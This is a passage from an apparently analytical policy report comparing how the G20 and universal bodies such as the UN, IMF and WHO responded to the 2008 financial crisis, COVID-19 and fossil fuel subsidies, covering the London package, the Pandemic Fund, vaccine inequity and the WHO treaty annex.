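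Romero and Patrick accept that some cutting of the agenda made sense. They distinguish a leaner agenda, which has a clear purpose, from a thinner one that abandons members' existing commitments. They were worried that the administration wiped all earlier documents from the G20's website on the day it took control. Sidiropoulos, who heads the South African Institute of International Affairs, objects to the idea of core business. She argues that finance cannot be separated from development and climate, and that the US themes ignore global financial rules that put poorer countries at a disadvantage.

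It is also doubtful that the United States confined itself to economics. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegates, who said that at the sherpas' June 2026 drafting session the US side pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, energy transition and gender, and to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". One delegate was plainly hostile to the US approach. If the delegates were right, though, the United States was making room for subjects no closer to the G20's original purpose than pandemics are.

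A G20 host can keep a subject off the agenda on its own, but it needs every other member's agreement to put its views into the declaration. On 4 December 2026 the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that other members were resisting an attempt by the US, that year's host, to rewrite the rules of world trade and legitimise President Trump's tariffs, and that Russia was looking for a compromise.

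A subject can also return to the agenda because of its economic effects, which is how nuclear weapons entered the Bali talks. Agriculture had lost its working group months before finance ministers met in April 2026, for the first time since the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The ministers issued no joint statement, but the US Treasury published a chair's statement on the conflict's effects on agricultural markets and promised further discussions on food and fertiliser.

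### The slower route through the UN

The UN's permanent staff can keep working on a subject after governments lose interest, and member states can give the staff instructions that last for years. In 2022 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory board on effective multilateralism, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. In 2023 the board proposed six broad changes, including stronger governance of current and emerging cross-border risks. The board could not make governments negotiate on its proposals, but they informed preparations for the Summit of the Future in September 2024, where governments adopted the Pact for the Future.

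Guterres also asked governments for standing authority to convene an emergency platform of states, UN bodies and others whenever a major global shock struck. They refused, and in the Pact asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing authorities. But they did acknowledge "rising catastrophic and existential risks" in the Pact's opening paragraphs, which is close to the recognition the T20 researchers had wanted from the G20.

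Just before the Pact was adopted, Russia proposed an amendment to protect matters within states' domestic jurisdiction from UN intervention. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the General Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. In the G20, negotiators would have had to find wording that Russia could accept, as they did in Bali, or go ahead without Russia.

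The Pact's clearest result so far is a scientific panel on AI, which the Assembly created in 2025 because of the Pact's annex on digital technology. The Pact has produced no comparable body for catastrophic risk in general. Leaders are due to review the whole Pact in 2028.

The UN's disaster risk office has concentrated on working out what counts as a catastrophe. In 2023, it and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, published a briefing note on hazards that could have catastrophic or existential effects. They also commissioned a background review for the note, published two years later as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025). It defines a global catastrophic risk as an event that could kill at least 10 percent of the world's population, or change humanity's future course, without making recovery impossible. The 1918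 influenza pandemic falls short of the 10 percent threshold, since even the highest estimate of its deaths, 100 million, was 5.4 percent of the population at the time.

Sundaram and Mani found that governments deal with global catastrophic risks one hazard at a time. The treaty banning biological weapons, for example, applies equally to a small attack and to one that could kill a large part of humanity. Even where governance is relatively advanced, it is unclear whether anyone has planned for the most extreme outcomes. Governments pay even less attention to the weaknesses that could turn a local disaster into a global one. A volcanic eruption near important shipping lanes and undersea cables could cause worldwide disruption without being enormous.

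Neither the briefing note nor the review obliges a government to do anything, but the T20 researchers did suggest using the note's methods for the paper they wanted from the G20. They also saw an opportunity at the UN, whose Sendai Framework for cooperation between governments on reducing disaster risk runs until 2030. They want the framework's successor to cover global catastrophic risk.

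## The financial crisis of 2008 and 2009: the G20 and the UN conference

Supporters of small groups cite the 2008 financial crisis more often than any other case. The G20 and the UN both took it up within a few months, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The crisis hurt almost every country, though it did not kill a large part of humanity. In the United Nations' *Outcome of the Conference on the World Financial and Economic Crisis* (2009), governments cited a forecast that the world economy would shrink by 2.6 percent that year, its first contraction since the Second World War. They also cited a World Bank estimate that more than 50 million people had already fallen into extreme poverty.

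### From finance ministers to leaders

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another. The G7 governments wanted help from countries outside their group that had large reserves, such as China and Saudi Arabia. President George W. Bush therefore invited the leaders of the G20 countries to Washington in November. The G20's finance ministers had been meeting since 1999, and using an existing group let Bush avoid an argument over whom to include.

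The leaders agreed on a long list of regulatory tasks and promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for a year. They met again in London in April 2009 and in Pittsburgh that September, where they promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies.

### The London package

Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, hosted the London summit. He announced a $5 trillion fiscal stimulus of extra government spending and tax cuts to revive demand, and a $1.1 trillion programme to support credit, growth and jobs.

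The $5 trillion included no new money. It was the total increase in G20 governments' borrowing between 2008 and 2010, as the *Financial Times* journalist Chris Giles explained in *Numbers mask lack of specifics*. Borrowing rises in any recession because tax revenue falls and more people claim benefits. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* reports that the United States and Britain had argued before the summit that these automatic increases should not count as stimulus, while the continental Europeans disagreed.

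The $1.1 trillion had four main parts. One was special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the IMF creates and that its members can exchange for dollars or other major currencies. The third column below follows Giles, and the last mainly follows the G20's *Progress Report on the Economic and Financial Actions* (2009), which the British government prepared that November.

| Part of the package | Announced | New in April 2009 | What followed |
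|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the IMF to lend | $500 billion | Little; Japan and the EU had already pledged about $200 billion | Pledges passed $500 billion by September 2009 |
| SDRs | $250 billion | All of it | The IMF issued them in August 2009 |
| Trade finance | $250 billion | $3–4 billion | Banks and buyers took up about $65 billion in six months |
| Development bank lending | $100 billion | Much of it, though some came forward from later years | The banks planned to lend about $300 billion in total over three years |

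Giles estimated that the new commitments came to less than $100 billion and that most of them were under way before the summit. His total seems to leave out the SDRs, although he described them as new money. Including them would raise the new money to at most about a third of the headline figure.

The SDRs were the fastest and clearest success. The IMF distributed them in proportion to its members' voting shares, so the G7 countries received 44 percent. Emerging and developing countries got nearly $100 billion, including about $18 billion for the poorest. The crisis also prompted enough members to ratify a smaller issue of SDRs that the IMF's governors had approved in 1997. The measure took effect in August 2009, and the IMF issued those SDRs, worth about $33 billion, the following month.

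The increase in IMF resources took longer. Before the crisis the IMF had about $250 billion. According to the IMF, governments pledged more than $300 billion in temporary loans while they negotiated permanent credit lines. These lines, worth about $581 billion, took effect only in March 2011 (IMF 2011). Gutner (2015) reports that IMF lending rose from less than $1 billion in 2007 to a peak of over $220 billion by 2011. But according to the IMF's own figures, its outstanding borrowing from members in 2011 was only about $39 billion. The extra money may still have helped, since a large reserve can calm investors even if no one uses it.

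The trade finance is the hardest part to verify. A take-up of $65 billion in six months was about the pace needed to reach $250 billion in two years. But the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and World Bank, complained in *Delivering the insufficient* (2009) that the G20 had given no source for the figure. The only actual programme the G20 cited had received commitments of $7.75 billion.

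### Bank rules and trade barriers

The London summit also created the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that the G7 had set up after the Asian crisis, and brought in every G20 country. The FSB coordinates national regulators but cannot make law, so the regulators have to apply the agreed standards at home. Patrick counts the FSB among the main reforms of the period, along with the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses.

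These reforms outlasted the crisis, but it is less clear how well they work when a very large bank fails. Credit Suisse was on the FSB's list of the world's most important banks, and Swiss regulators had prepared a plan for winding it down. When it collapsed in March 2023, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead, with government guarantees.

The pledge against protectionism had a poor start. By March 2009 the World Bank had found that 17 G20 members had introduced measures restricting trade since the crisis began. The leaders nevertheless extended the pledge to the end of 2010 when they met in London. Governments could also favour their own companies without raising a tariff, for example by pressing rescued banks to lend at home.

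Still, the tariff wars of the 1930s did not recur. The G20's pledge may have helped, but members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already had legal limits on their tariffs and could bring complaints against one another. The evidence does not separate the effect of the pledge from that of the WTO treaty.

### The Stiglitz commission

Miguel d'Escoto Brockmann, a Nicaraguan priest and former foreign minister, was president of the UN General Assembly that year. He wanted all 192 UN members, which he called the "G-192", to take part in the response. He appointed a commission of experts under Joseph Stiglitz, an American economist and Nobel laureate.

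The commission's draft proposals, in the UN General Assembly's *Recommendations by the Commission of Experts* (2009), came out two weeks before the London summit. The commission asked rich countries to spend 1 percent of their stimulus packages in developing countries, on top of existing aid. It also proposed an international bankruptcy court for governments that could not pay their debts, and a panel of economists modelled on the UN's climate panel.

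The commission's most ambitious economic proposal was a new global reserve system. Developing countries were saving large amounts of dollars and other major currencies to protect themselves in a crisis, partly because they disliked the conditions attached to IMF loans. These savings were in effect cheap loans from poor countries to rich ones. Under this plan, an institution would regularly issue something like SDRs on a much larger scale, so that countries could build reserves without lending so much to the United States or Europe.

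The commission also wanted a Global Economic Coordination Council within the UN, where leaders would meet every year. Groups of countries would share representatives, so that the council included every continent but stayed small enough to make decisions. The commission called this a "democratically representative alternative to the G-20". It therefore accepted much of the practical case for a small group but objected to how the G20's members had been chosen.

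The G20 did agree to two things the commission had asked for, a new issue of SDRs and ratification of the 1997 issue. The commission probably deserves little credit, since finance ministries were already discussing both.

### The UN conference of June 2009

D'Escoto planned a summit for 1 to 3 June but postponed it by three weeks because governments could not agree on a text. According to Global Policy Forum, developing countries wanted a major role for the UN, while the United States and the EU tried to prevent this. D'Escoto made the talks harder by issuing his own draft alongside the one from the two ambassadors leading the negotiations.

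Few leaders came to the UN conference. Pamela Falk of CBS News, in *U.N. Finance Summit A Bust*, counted 140 participating countries but only a dozen presidents and prime ministers. Global Issues' *Q&A* (2009) reported 126 countries, with two heads of state and ten heads of government. No Western leader attended, according to Reuters' *Poor nations plead for money at UN crisis meeting* (2009). Dean Barrow, the prime minister of Belize, said that Caribbean governments saw this as disrespect (United Nations, *Press Conference by Caribbean Community Leaders on UN Economic Conference*, 2009).

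Western leaders snubbed the UN conference, and The National's *UN summit fizzles* noted that Hugo Chávez of Venezuela and Evo Morales of Bolivia, two of d'Escoto's natural allies, also stayed away.

More than 100 delegations spoke, and on 26 June the conference adopted its outcome document by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Wide-Ranging Proposals to Mitigate World Financial Crisis Adopted by Consensus* (2009). The document included little of the commission's programme. Governments acknowledged that many states wanted further study of the reserve system, and that they would first need to agree on what to study. They asked the UN Economic and Social Council to consider whether to set up the panel of experts. They left out the new council and the 1 percent contribution.

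The states at the UN conference supported the special drawing rights (SDRs) agreed at the G20's London summit and called on G20 countries to keep their promises and monitor their own progress. They also accepted that a developing country running out of reserves could, as a last resort, temporarily restrict the movement of capital and seek a pause in its debt payments. Their acceptance of these measures mattered to countries that had no seat in London, though it created no new right.

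The United States objected even to this. Immediately after the adoption, John Sammis (2009) said in *Statement by John F. Sammis, Alternate Head of Delegation* that decisions about the IMF belonged to its shareholders and that the UN lacked the "expertise or mandate" to guide discussion of reserve systems or the wider financial architecture. Votes in the IMF depend largely on economic size, and the United States alone has enough to block the most important decisions. Moving those discussions to the General Assembly, where each country has one vote, would have removed that advantage.

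The Assembly set up a working group in July to follow up the conference. Governments never created the Global Economic Coordination Council.

The G20 moved far more money than the UN conference, but it relied on the IMF, which then had 186 members, to issue the SDRs and make most of the new loans. The London summit showed what a few large shareholders can do when they agree on instructions for a nearly universal institution, though it is weaker evidence of what the G20 could have done without one.

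### How much of the recovery was due to the G20

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, gave the best-known defence of the response in *The System Worked* (2013), answering critics who thought international economic cooperation had broken down. He judged the response by what happened to the economy, what policies governments adopted, and whether international institutions held up and adapted.

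Drezner compares the crisis's economic effects with those of the Great Depression. House prices and world share prices fell further in the first ten months of the 2008 crisis than in the same period after 1929, but output and trade recovered much sooner. The major powers supported their economies and avoided a trade war. They also gave emerging economies a larger institutional role and wrote new financial rules. Drezner accepts that some of the policies could have been better.

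This is good evidence that the overall response was better than in the 1930s, but weaker evidence that the G20 helped, because much of the response came before its leaders acted. Six major central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008. By the end of that month, the US Federal Reserve had agreed to supply dollars to 14 foreign central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea. China announced its large stimulus a few days before the Washington summit, and the US Congress passed its own in February 2009. American share prices stopped falling on 9 March, more than three weeks before the London summit.

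The IMF Independent Evaluation Office attributes the end of the panic to central bank lending and the rescue of major financial institutions. It credits government budgets with limiting the loss of output.

The G20's strongest claim to credit is therefore for the increase in the IMF's resources. Bernes, writing for the same evaluation office, found that the G20 initiated the increase and the IMF played a supporting role. Most countries had no arrangement with the Federal Reserve, so the IMF was often the only place they could turn to for dollars.

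Patrick accepts that the system may have worked, but thinks "collective panic" made governments cooperate. Once some economies recovered faster than others, their interests diverged and reform slowed. For example, IMF members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies a larger share of the votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. Bernes found that this delay made it harder for the IMF to take a central role in global cooperation.

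### Toronto and the turn to austerity

In Pittsburgh the leaders had promised to keep up their support until the recovery was secure. Only nine months later, in Toronto in June 2010, the advanced economies promised to at least halve their budget deficits by 2013. Unemployment was still high in much of Europe and the United States.

If many countries cut spending together, each buys less from the others, which makes the cuts more damaging. The IMF had recommended combining such cuts with low interest rates. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *IEO report criticises IMF policy recommendations* (2014), the IMF's evaluators later concluded that this mix was "less than fully effective in promoting recovery" between 2010 and 2012 and had worsened the harmful effects on other countries. Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, strongly rejected the finding on austerity.

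The criticism is persuasive, and the Toronto summit shows that a small group of governments can quickly agree on a bad policy. But it is hard to know how much the summit changed. Greece had nearly run out of money that spring, which frightened other governments with large debts, and Britain's new government had been elected promising cuts. These governments would probably have cut spending even without a G20 declaration. At most, the summit made it easier for them to defend the policy at home.

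### Which other risks resemble the crisis

In 2008 the losses were immediate, visible and shared. China held about $700 billion of US government debt, so it had good reason to want the American economy to recover. A pandemic also spreads quickly and threatens every country, although governments may compete for the same vaccines. Climate change does its damage over decades and hurts some countries far more than others. A government may believe that it gains from staying ahead of its rivals in nuclear weapons or frontier AI, even if everyone would lose from a disaster.

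Finance also had institutions ready to act. Central banks could lend at once, and the IMF could issue SDRs under rules its members had agreed decades earlier. The WHO can coordinate the response to an outbreak but has no comparable source of money. Britain has cited the London summit as a model for frontier AI, but that field has no equivalent of the IMF.

Governments were able to repair much of the damage after the banks had failed. That would be impossible after a nuclear war, and perhaps after the release of an engineered virus. For such risks, the G20's record before September 2008 is more relevant than its record afterwards. Its finance ministers had been meeting for nine years to prevent financial crises, and they did not prevent this one.

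## Pandemics: the G20's funds and the WHO's treaty

COVID-19 reached nearly every country within a few months of the first reported cases in Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019. The WHO and others estimate that it killed up to 20 million people. As in 2009, governments worked through both the G20 and a universal institution, this time the WHO. The G20 mostly raised money, while the WHO's members mostly negotiated rules. Neither got enough vaccine to poor countries while doses were scarce.

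### The emergency summit and the debt suspension

Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency in 2020 and brought the leaders together by video on 26 March, about two weeks after the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. The leaders said they were putting more than $5 trillion into the world economy. Like the $5 trillion announced at the London summit, this was mostly the total of what governments were doing at home. They also promised to strengthen the WHO. Less than three weeks later President Trump suspended US payments to it, and in April the G20's health ministers failed to agree on a joint statement, reportedly because the United States objected to the language on the WHO.

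The quickest practical help for poor countries was the Debt Service Suspension Initiative. In April 2020 the G20's finance ministers offered 73 countries a pause in debt payments to other governments, and asked private lenders to do the same. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, expected this to free about $20 billion that year, $12 billion of it from governments. By November governments had deferred about $5.7 billion in payments and private lenders almost nothing. Some eligible countries did not apply because they feared that lenders would charge them more later.

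The G20 extended the pause to the end of 2021, by which time 48 countries had put off paying $12.9 billion, all of which they still owed. The Jubilee Debt Campaign, a British pressure group, calculated in October 2021 that 46 of these countries had deferred $10.9 billion but still had to pay $36.4 billion to other lenders and on debts outside the scheme. An assessment in the Stimson Center's *G20 2026* lists the COVID debt initiatives among the G20's successes. The G20 did act quickly, but the relief was small.

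More money came through the IMF, as it had in 2009. In August 2021 the IMF issued $650 billion in special drawing rights, after the Biden administration dropped its predecessor's opposition. Low-income countries received about $21 billion of this. They pay interest on whatever they use but have no repayment deadline.

### What the 2021 panel asked for

In January 2021 the G20, under Italy's presidency, asked a panel mainly of economists and financiers how to pay for preventing the next pandemic. In June the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age* (2021) called for at least $15 billion a year in international money on top of existing aid. The panel wanted each country to contribute a share agreed in advance, instead of relying on appeals for donations. A board of health and finance ministers, loosely modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would check that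 the money was sufficient and well spent.

South Africa reconvened the panel in 2025. Its second report, the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025), cited an estimate that future pandemics will cost the world more than $700 billion a year on average. If that is right, $15 billion a year would pay for itself by reducing the losses by little more than 2 percent. Governments have nevertheless provided much less than the panel asked for:

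| What the panel asked for in 2021 | What governments had done by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| $15 billion a year in new international money | Funding "far short" of this, in the panel's words |
| A fund raising $10 billion a year from pre-agreed shares | The Pandemic Fund, with voluntary pledges of nearly $3 billion in total |
| A Global Health Threats Board with a permanent secretariat | A joint task force of finance and health ministries, without a home in the G20 in 2026 |
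| Membership dues covering two-thirds of the WHO's base budget, up from a quarter | A decision by WHO members to aim for half by about 2030 |
| Fast, large-scale lending once a pandemic starts | A guide to existing sources of money, but no fund for pandemic response comparable to the Pandemic Fund |

The WHO's members came closer to meeting the panel's request on dues than the G20 did on the fund. They approved increases of 20 percent in both 2023 and 2025. But the increases will raise less money because the United States, which had been the largest payer, has left.

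The G20's leaders set up the task force at their 2021 summit in Rome. According to WHO's *G20 Joint Finance Health Task Force (JFHTF)*, the task force helped design the Pandemic Fund and later ran simulation exercises on paying for an outbreak response. During the mpox emergency of 2024, ministers asked its secretariat to compare the money needed with the money governments had committed. The work was useful, but the task force had no authority over anyone's spending.

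The task force's place in the G20 also depended on the next host, the United States. Dederichs and Keinhorst (2025), two officials at Germany's health ministry, reported in *Article on the G20 Health Ministers’ Meeting in Polokwane* that the United States would not continue the task force within the G20 in 2026 and wanted its technical work to move to the World Bank. Germany, France, Japan and others argued for a voluntary arrangement that the G20 could later take back. In the G20's *Chair’s Summary* (2025) of the ministers' discussion, South Africa noted "a range of views" on the task force's future. The World Bank promised to keep its guide to emergency financing up to date.

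### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund was the G20's most lasting creation of the period. It opened in November 2022, seventeen months after the panel's report, with $1.4 billion in pledges. The World Bank hosts it and the WHO provides technical leadership. It gives low- and middle-income countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

By June 2026, 28 governments and other donors had pledged nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund (Pandemic Fund, 2026). At the rate the panel recommended, the total would have been about $36 billion. The Fund had awarded $1.4 billion in grants to 67 projects covering 128 countries. The latest round, in February 2026, provided $499.6 million for 20 projects, according to *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* (Fletcher, 2026). Countries have asked for more than six times what the Fund had available.

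The Fund also claims to have unlocked another $10.1 billion, of which $4.0 billion came from recipients' own budgets and the rest from international partners. Some of that money would probably have gone to health anyway, so the true effect is likely smaller. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) provides better evidence. It covers 31 outbreaks that projects tracked against a common target of seven days to detect an outbreak, one to report it and seven to respond. Projects met the target in 52 percent of these outbreaks, compared with 14 percent in the previous report. The increase is encouraging, though the earlier figure came from only a few outbreaks.

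Before the Fund opened, campaigners worried that donors would control it. The Devex opinion article *Here we go again … Pandemic preparedness financing* asked whether poorer countries and civil society would get an equal voice. They mostly did, as the board gives nine of its 21 votes to donor governments, nine to countries that could receive grants, two to civil society groups and one to foundations. Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges* reported that civil society won its two seats only after heavy lobbying.

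The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* page lists separate donor seats for the United States, the European Commission, Germany and Italy. China shares a seat with Saudi Arabia, and India shares one with Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Every donor seat includes at least one G20 member. Recipients can help decide where the money goes, but they cannot make the donors give more.

The Fund acted quickly in the Ebola outbreak of 2026, but it had to use money meant for preparedness because there was no separate fund for a response. The WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May over a strain of the virus with no vaccine or treatment. By 2 June the Fund's board had approved up to $220.6 million for the response, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). Up to $175.7 million of this was to come from projects already under way in the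 region, and the rest from speeding up the approval of projects in preparation.

### Vaccines in 2021

In 2021 the main problem was getting doses. Companies in a few G20 countries made nearly all the vaccines, and rich governments had ordered much of the early supply before regulators approved it. The WHO and its partners had set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines and distribute them fairly around the world. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but managed fewer than 1 billion.

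COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as infections surged, India largely stopped exporting vaccines, and it did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. The European Union required companies to get permission to export vaccines, and the United States used emergency powers to give its own orders priority.

In November 2020, G20 leaders promised to "spare no effort" to make vaccines affordable and available to everyone, but they did not commit to a number of doses. In May 2021, at a Global Health Summit hosted by Italy and the European Commission, the EU promised to donate 100 million doses by the end of the year, and three companies promised to supply 1.3 billion at cost or at reduced prices. The G7 then promised to donate 870 million doses over the next year. The People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, calculated in October 2021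 that rich countries had promised 1.8 billion doses in all and delivered 261 million, or 14 percent.

That month in Rome, the G20's leaders backed the WHO's targets of vaccinating 40 percent of people in every country by the end of 2021 and 70 percent by the middle of 2022. Just over half of the WHO's members met the first target, and fewer than a third met the second.

In November 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that more than 80 percent of vaccines had gone to G20 countries. About two-thirds of the world's people live in those countries, so they had received roughly twice as many doses per person as the rest of the world. The gap was far wider for low-income countries, which had about 9 percent of the world's population but had received 0.6 percent of the doses. Supplies improved in 2022, and COVAX delivered almost 2 billion doses before it closed at the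 end of 2023, but by then most people had already been infected. Many donated doses arrived close to their expiry date, and poor countries turned down more than 100 million in December 2021 alone.

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that reaching the 40 percent target everywhere would have prevented about 600,000 more deaths in 2021. *The Pandemic Agreement* (2026), a sceptical paper on the WHO treaty, reasonably objects that equal supplies do not bring equal benefits, because African populations are much younger and so faced less danger from the virus. This weakens the case for giving every country the same number of doses per person, but it does not justify vaccinating healthy young adults in rich countries before elderly people and nurses in poor ones.

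### The patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa, both G20 members, asked the WTO to let governments suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests until most of the world was immune. More than 100 countries backed the proposal. The EU, Britain and Switzerland opposed it. The United States supported it in May 2021, but only for vaccines.

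Supporters expected a waiver to let more factories produce vaccines. Opponents said that it would discourage research and that the real shortage was of raw materials and expertise. Moderna's case offers some evidence for the second point. The company had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company quickly copied its vaccine. Scientists at Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO-backed programme, made a laboratory version in early 2022 without Moderna's help, but were still far from mass production. A waiver that also forced companies to share their methods might have done more, though the WTO had no practical way to enforce such a requirement.

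The WTO's members decide by consensus and did not agree until June 2022, when vaccines were already plentiful. They allowed developing countries to override patents on COVID-19 vaccines for five years, but left out treatments and tests. No country is known to have used the decision to make a vaccine. The G20 could not have settled the matter sooner, since its own members were on both sides.

### The WHO's new rules

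The WHO's members responded with two legal texts. In June 2024 they agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations. These created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency", required each country to name an authority to carry out the regulations, and set up a committee to help countries do so. The amendments took effect in September 2025 without ratification, under the regulations' opt-out rule. The United States had rejected them that July.

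The Pandemic Agreement took longer. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate it, missed their deadline of May 2024 and finished the text in April 2025. In the World Health Assembly's committee, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Russia and Iran. The Assembly adopted the treaty the next day, 20 May. The United States had stopped negotiating in January, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO. Small delegations gained influence by working together, and Global Health Matters' *Behind the scenes of the pandemic agreement* describes how 47 African countries came to agree on common positions.

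Countries that join the treaty must make plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, including those that start in animals. They must also protect their health workers and promote vaccine production in more parts of the world. Many of these duties are loosely worded. Companies would transfer technology on "mutually agreed terms", for example, which leaves them free to refuse. The treaty also gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel restrictions or vaccinations.

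### Why the annex divided rich and poor states

The treaty's most specific promises are in its system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. A laboratory that found a new pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence through a network that the WHO coordinates. Participating companies would sign contracts with the WHO and, in a pandemic, aim to give it access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest to the WHO at affordable prices.

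Negotiators left the details to an annex, and the treaty cannot take effect until they finish the annex. After that, 60 countries have to ratify the treaty.

Poor countries want firm guarantees partly because of an earlier dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that a company had used one to develop a vaccine Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a system for pandemic influenza in which companies sign contracts promising a share of their products. The annex would create a similar system for other diseases.

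In September 2026 the developing countries' main request was for standard contracts, according to *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026). Pakistan, speaking for the eastern Mediterranean region, refused to rely on voluntary contributions or goodwill. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had promised.

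The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares an African "federated" model with a European "hybrid" one and finds that both include binding contracts. But they differ on where samples and data should be kept and when a company's obligations should begin. Under the African proposal, countries or regions would keep control of the data, and a company would have to sign a contract before seeing the data. Negotiators also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms. If it contained only minimum terms, the WHO would have to bargain with each company.

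The African model gives poor countries the most leverage, but it could slow research in the first days of an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need the pathogen's sequence. A looser system would be faster, but companies might get what they need from a public database and owe nothing. Pakistan answered that countries would share quickly only if they could see what they would get in return (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Indonesia's behaviour in 2007 supports this. Strong guarantees may therefore be worth some delay in ordinary times, if an emergency rule gives scientists the data at once.

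The negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. In June the WHO appealed to smaller groups of countries for help. allAfrica's *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026), written jointly from Geneva and Brasília, asked leaders to give their negotiators enough flexibility to finish by 17 July, but they did not finish by then. In September the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for an end to the talks. On 13 November, after two more weeks of negotiation, the co-chair from Brazil reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members now aim to finish the annex in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

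### Money from a few, duties for many

The Pandemic Fund can do some good with whatever it receives. If half the donors refuse to pay, it can still use the other half's money to train laboratory staff in Rwanda. Sharing virus samples requires wider participation, because a new virus could appear in any country and only the government there can promise to share it. Most countries are outside the G20, so an agreement among its members could not secure samples from them. That is the strongest reason to negotiate the annex at the WHO, even though it takes years.

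The G20 acted faster than the WHO, and its fund was making grants before the WHO's members had finished their treaty. The fund has also survived a G20 presidency with little interest in health, because it has its own board and staff at the World Bank. The United States still held a seat on that board in late 2025, after giving notice that it would leave the WHO. The task force did not have this independence from the G20. A small group can therefore start something that lasts, but it needs to hand the work to a permanent institution while its members still agree. Countries are not obliged to pay into the fund. The panel had proposed shares to prevent free-riding.

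The WHO's treaty would create obligations before the next emergency, when no government yet knows whether it will be short of vaccines. The G20's members made their promises in 2021, when they already had doses that their own voters wanted. The treaty's contracts would be with companies, so American manufacturers could sign them even though the United States is not a member of the WHO.

A contract may not secure supplies if the country where the factory is located blocks exports. Under the treaty, governments should keep emergency trade restrictions targeted and temporary, but they are not forbidden to impose them. In 2025 the G20's panel expected countries to look after their own people first in another pandemic. It therefore recommended spreading vaccine production across more regions, so that fewer countries would depend on export decisions made in Delhi, Brussels or Washington.

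## Climate: fossil fuel subsidies, the Copenhagen Accord and the phase-down of HFCs

Nearly every state belongs to the UN's climate convention, but its members, unlike the WHO's, have never agreed on a voting rule. They decide almost everything by consensus, so governments have often taken parts of the climate problem to smaller groups.

### The G20's promise on fossil fuel subsidies

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to "phase out and rationalize over the medium term inefficient fossil fuel subsidies" while supporting the poorest. Skovgaard (2021), in *The G20 and Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, traces the idea to White House economists, who wanted a climate measure that also made economic sense at a time when the UN talks seemed stuck. Some G20 members had tried to raise the subject for five years, but others, particularly Saudi Arabia, had blocked it. In 2009 the United States,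 as host, drafted the text itself and took it to the leaders instead of the finance ministers.

The wording became looser as members negotiated it. The American draft set a deadline of five years, but China had this changed to "medium term". Brazil, Russia, India and China added "rationalize", which lets a government adjust a subsidy instead of ending it. Members did not define "inefficient", which was meant to allow exceptions such as help with heating bills for poor American households. They later failed to agree on a definition and left it to each government. Seven members, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, reported that they had nothing to phase out.

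An invented example helps explain how they could disagree so widely. Suppose a country produces petrol for $0.20 a litre and sells it at home for $0.30, but could export it for $0.70. Saudi Arabia holds that a price above the cost of production involves no subsidy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) would count a subsidy of $0.40, the gap between the home price and the export price. If burning the litre also did $0.50 of damage through air pollution and climate change, the IMF's widest measure would be $0.90.

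Aldy (2015), in *Policy surveillance in the G-20 fossil fuel subsidies agreement*, compared governments' own figures with outside estimates for 2011. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supplied the middle figure for the United States:

| Country | Government's own figure | IEA or OECD estimate | IMF estimate with environmental costs |
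|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 61 | 112 |
| Russia | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| China | 0 | 31 | 280 |
| India | 14 | 40 | 84 |
| Indonesia | 15 | 21 | 45 |
| United States | 4 | 12 | 517 |

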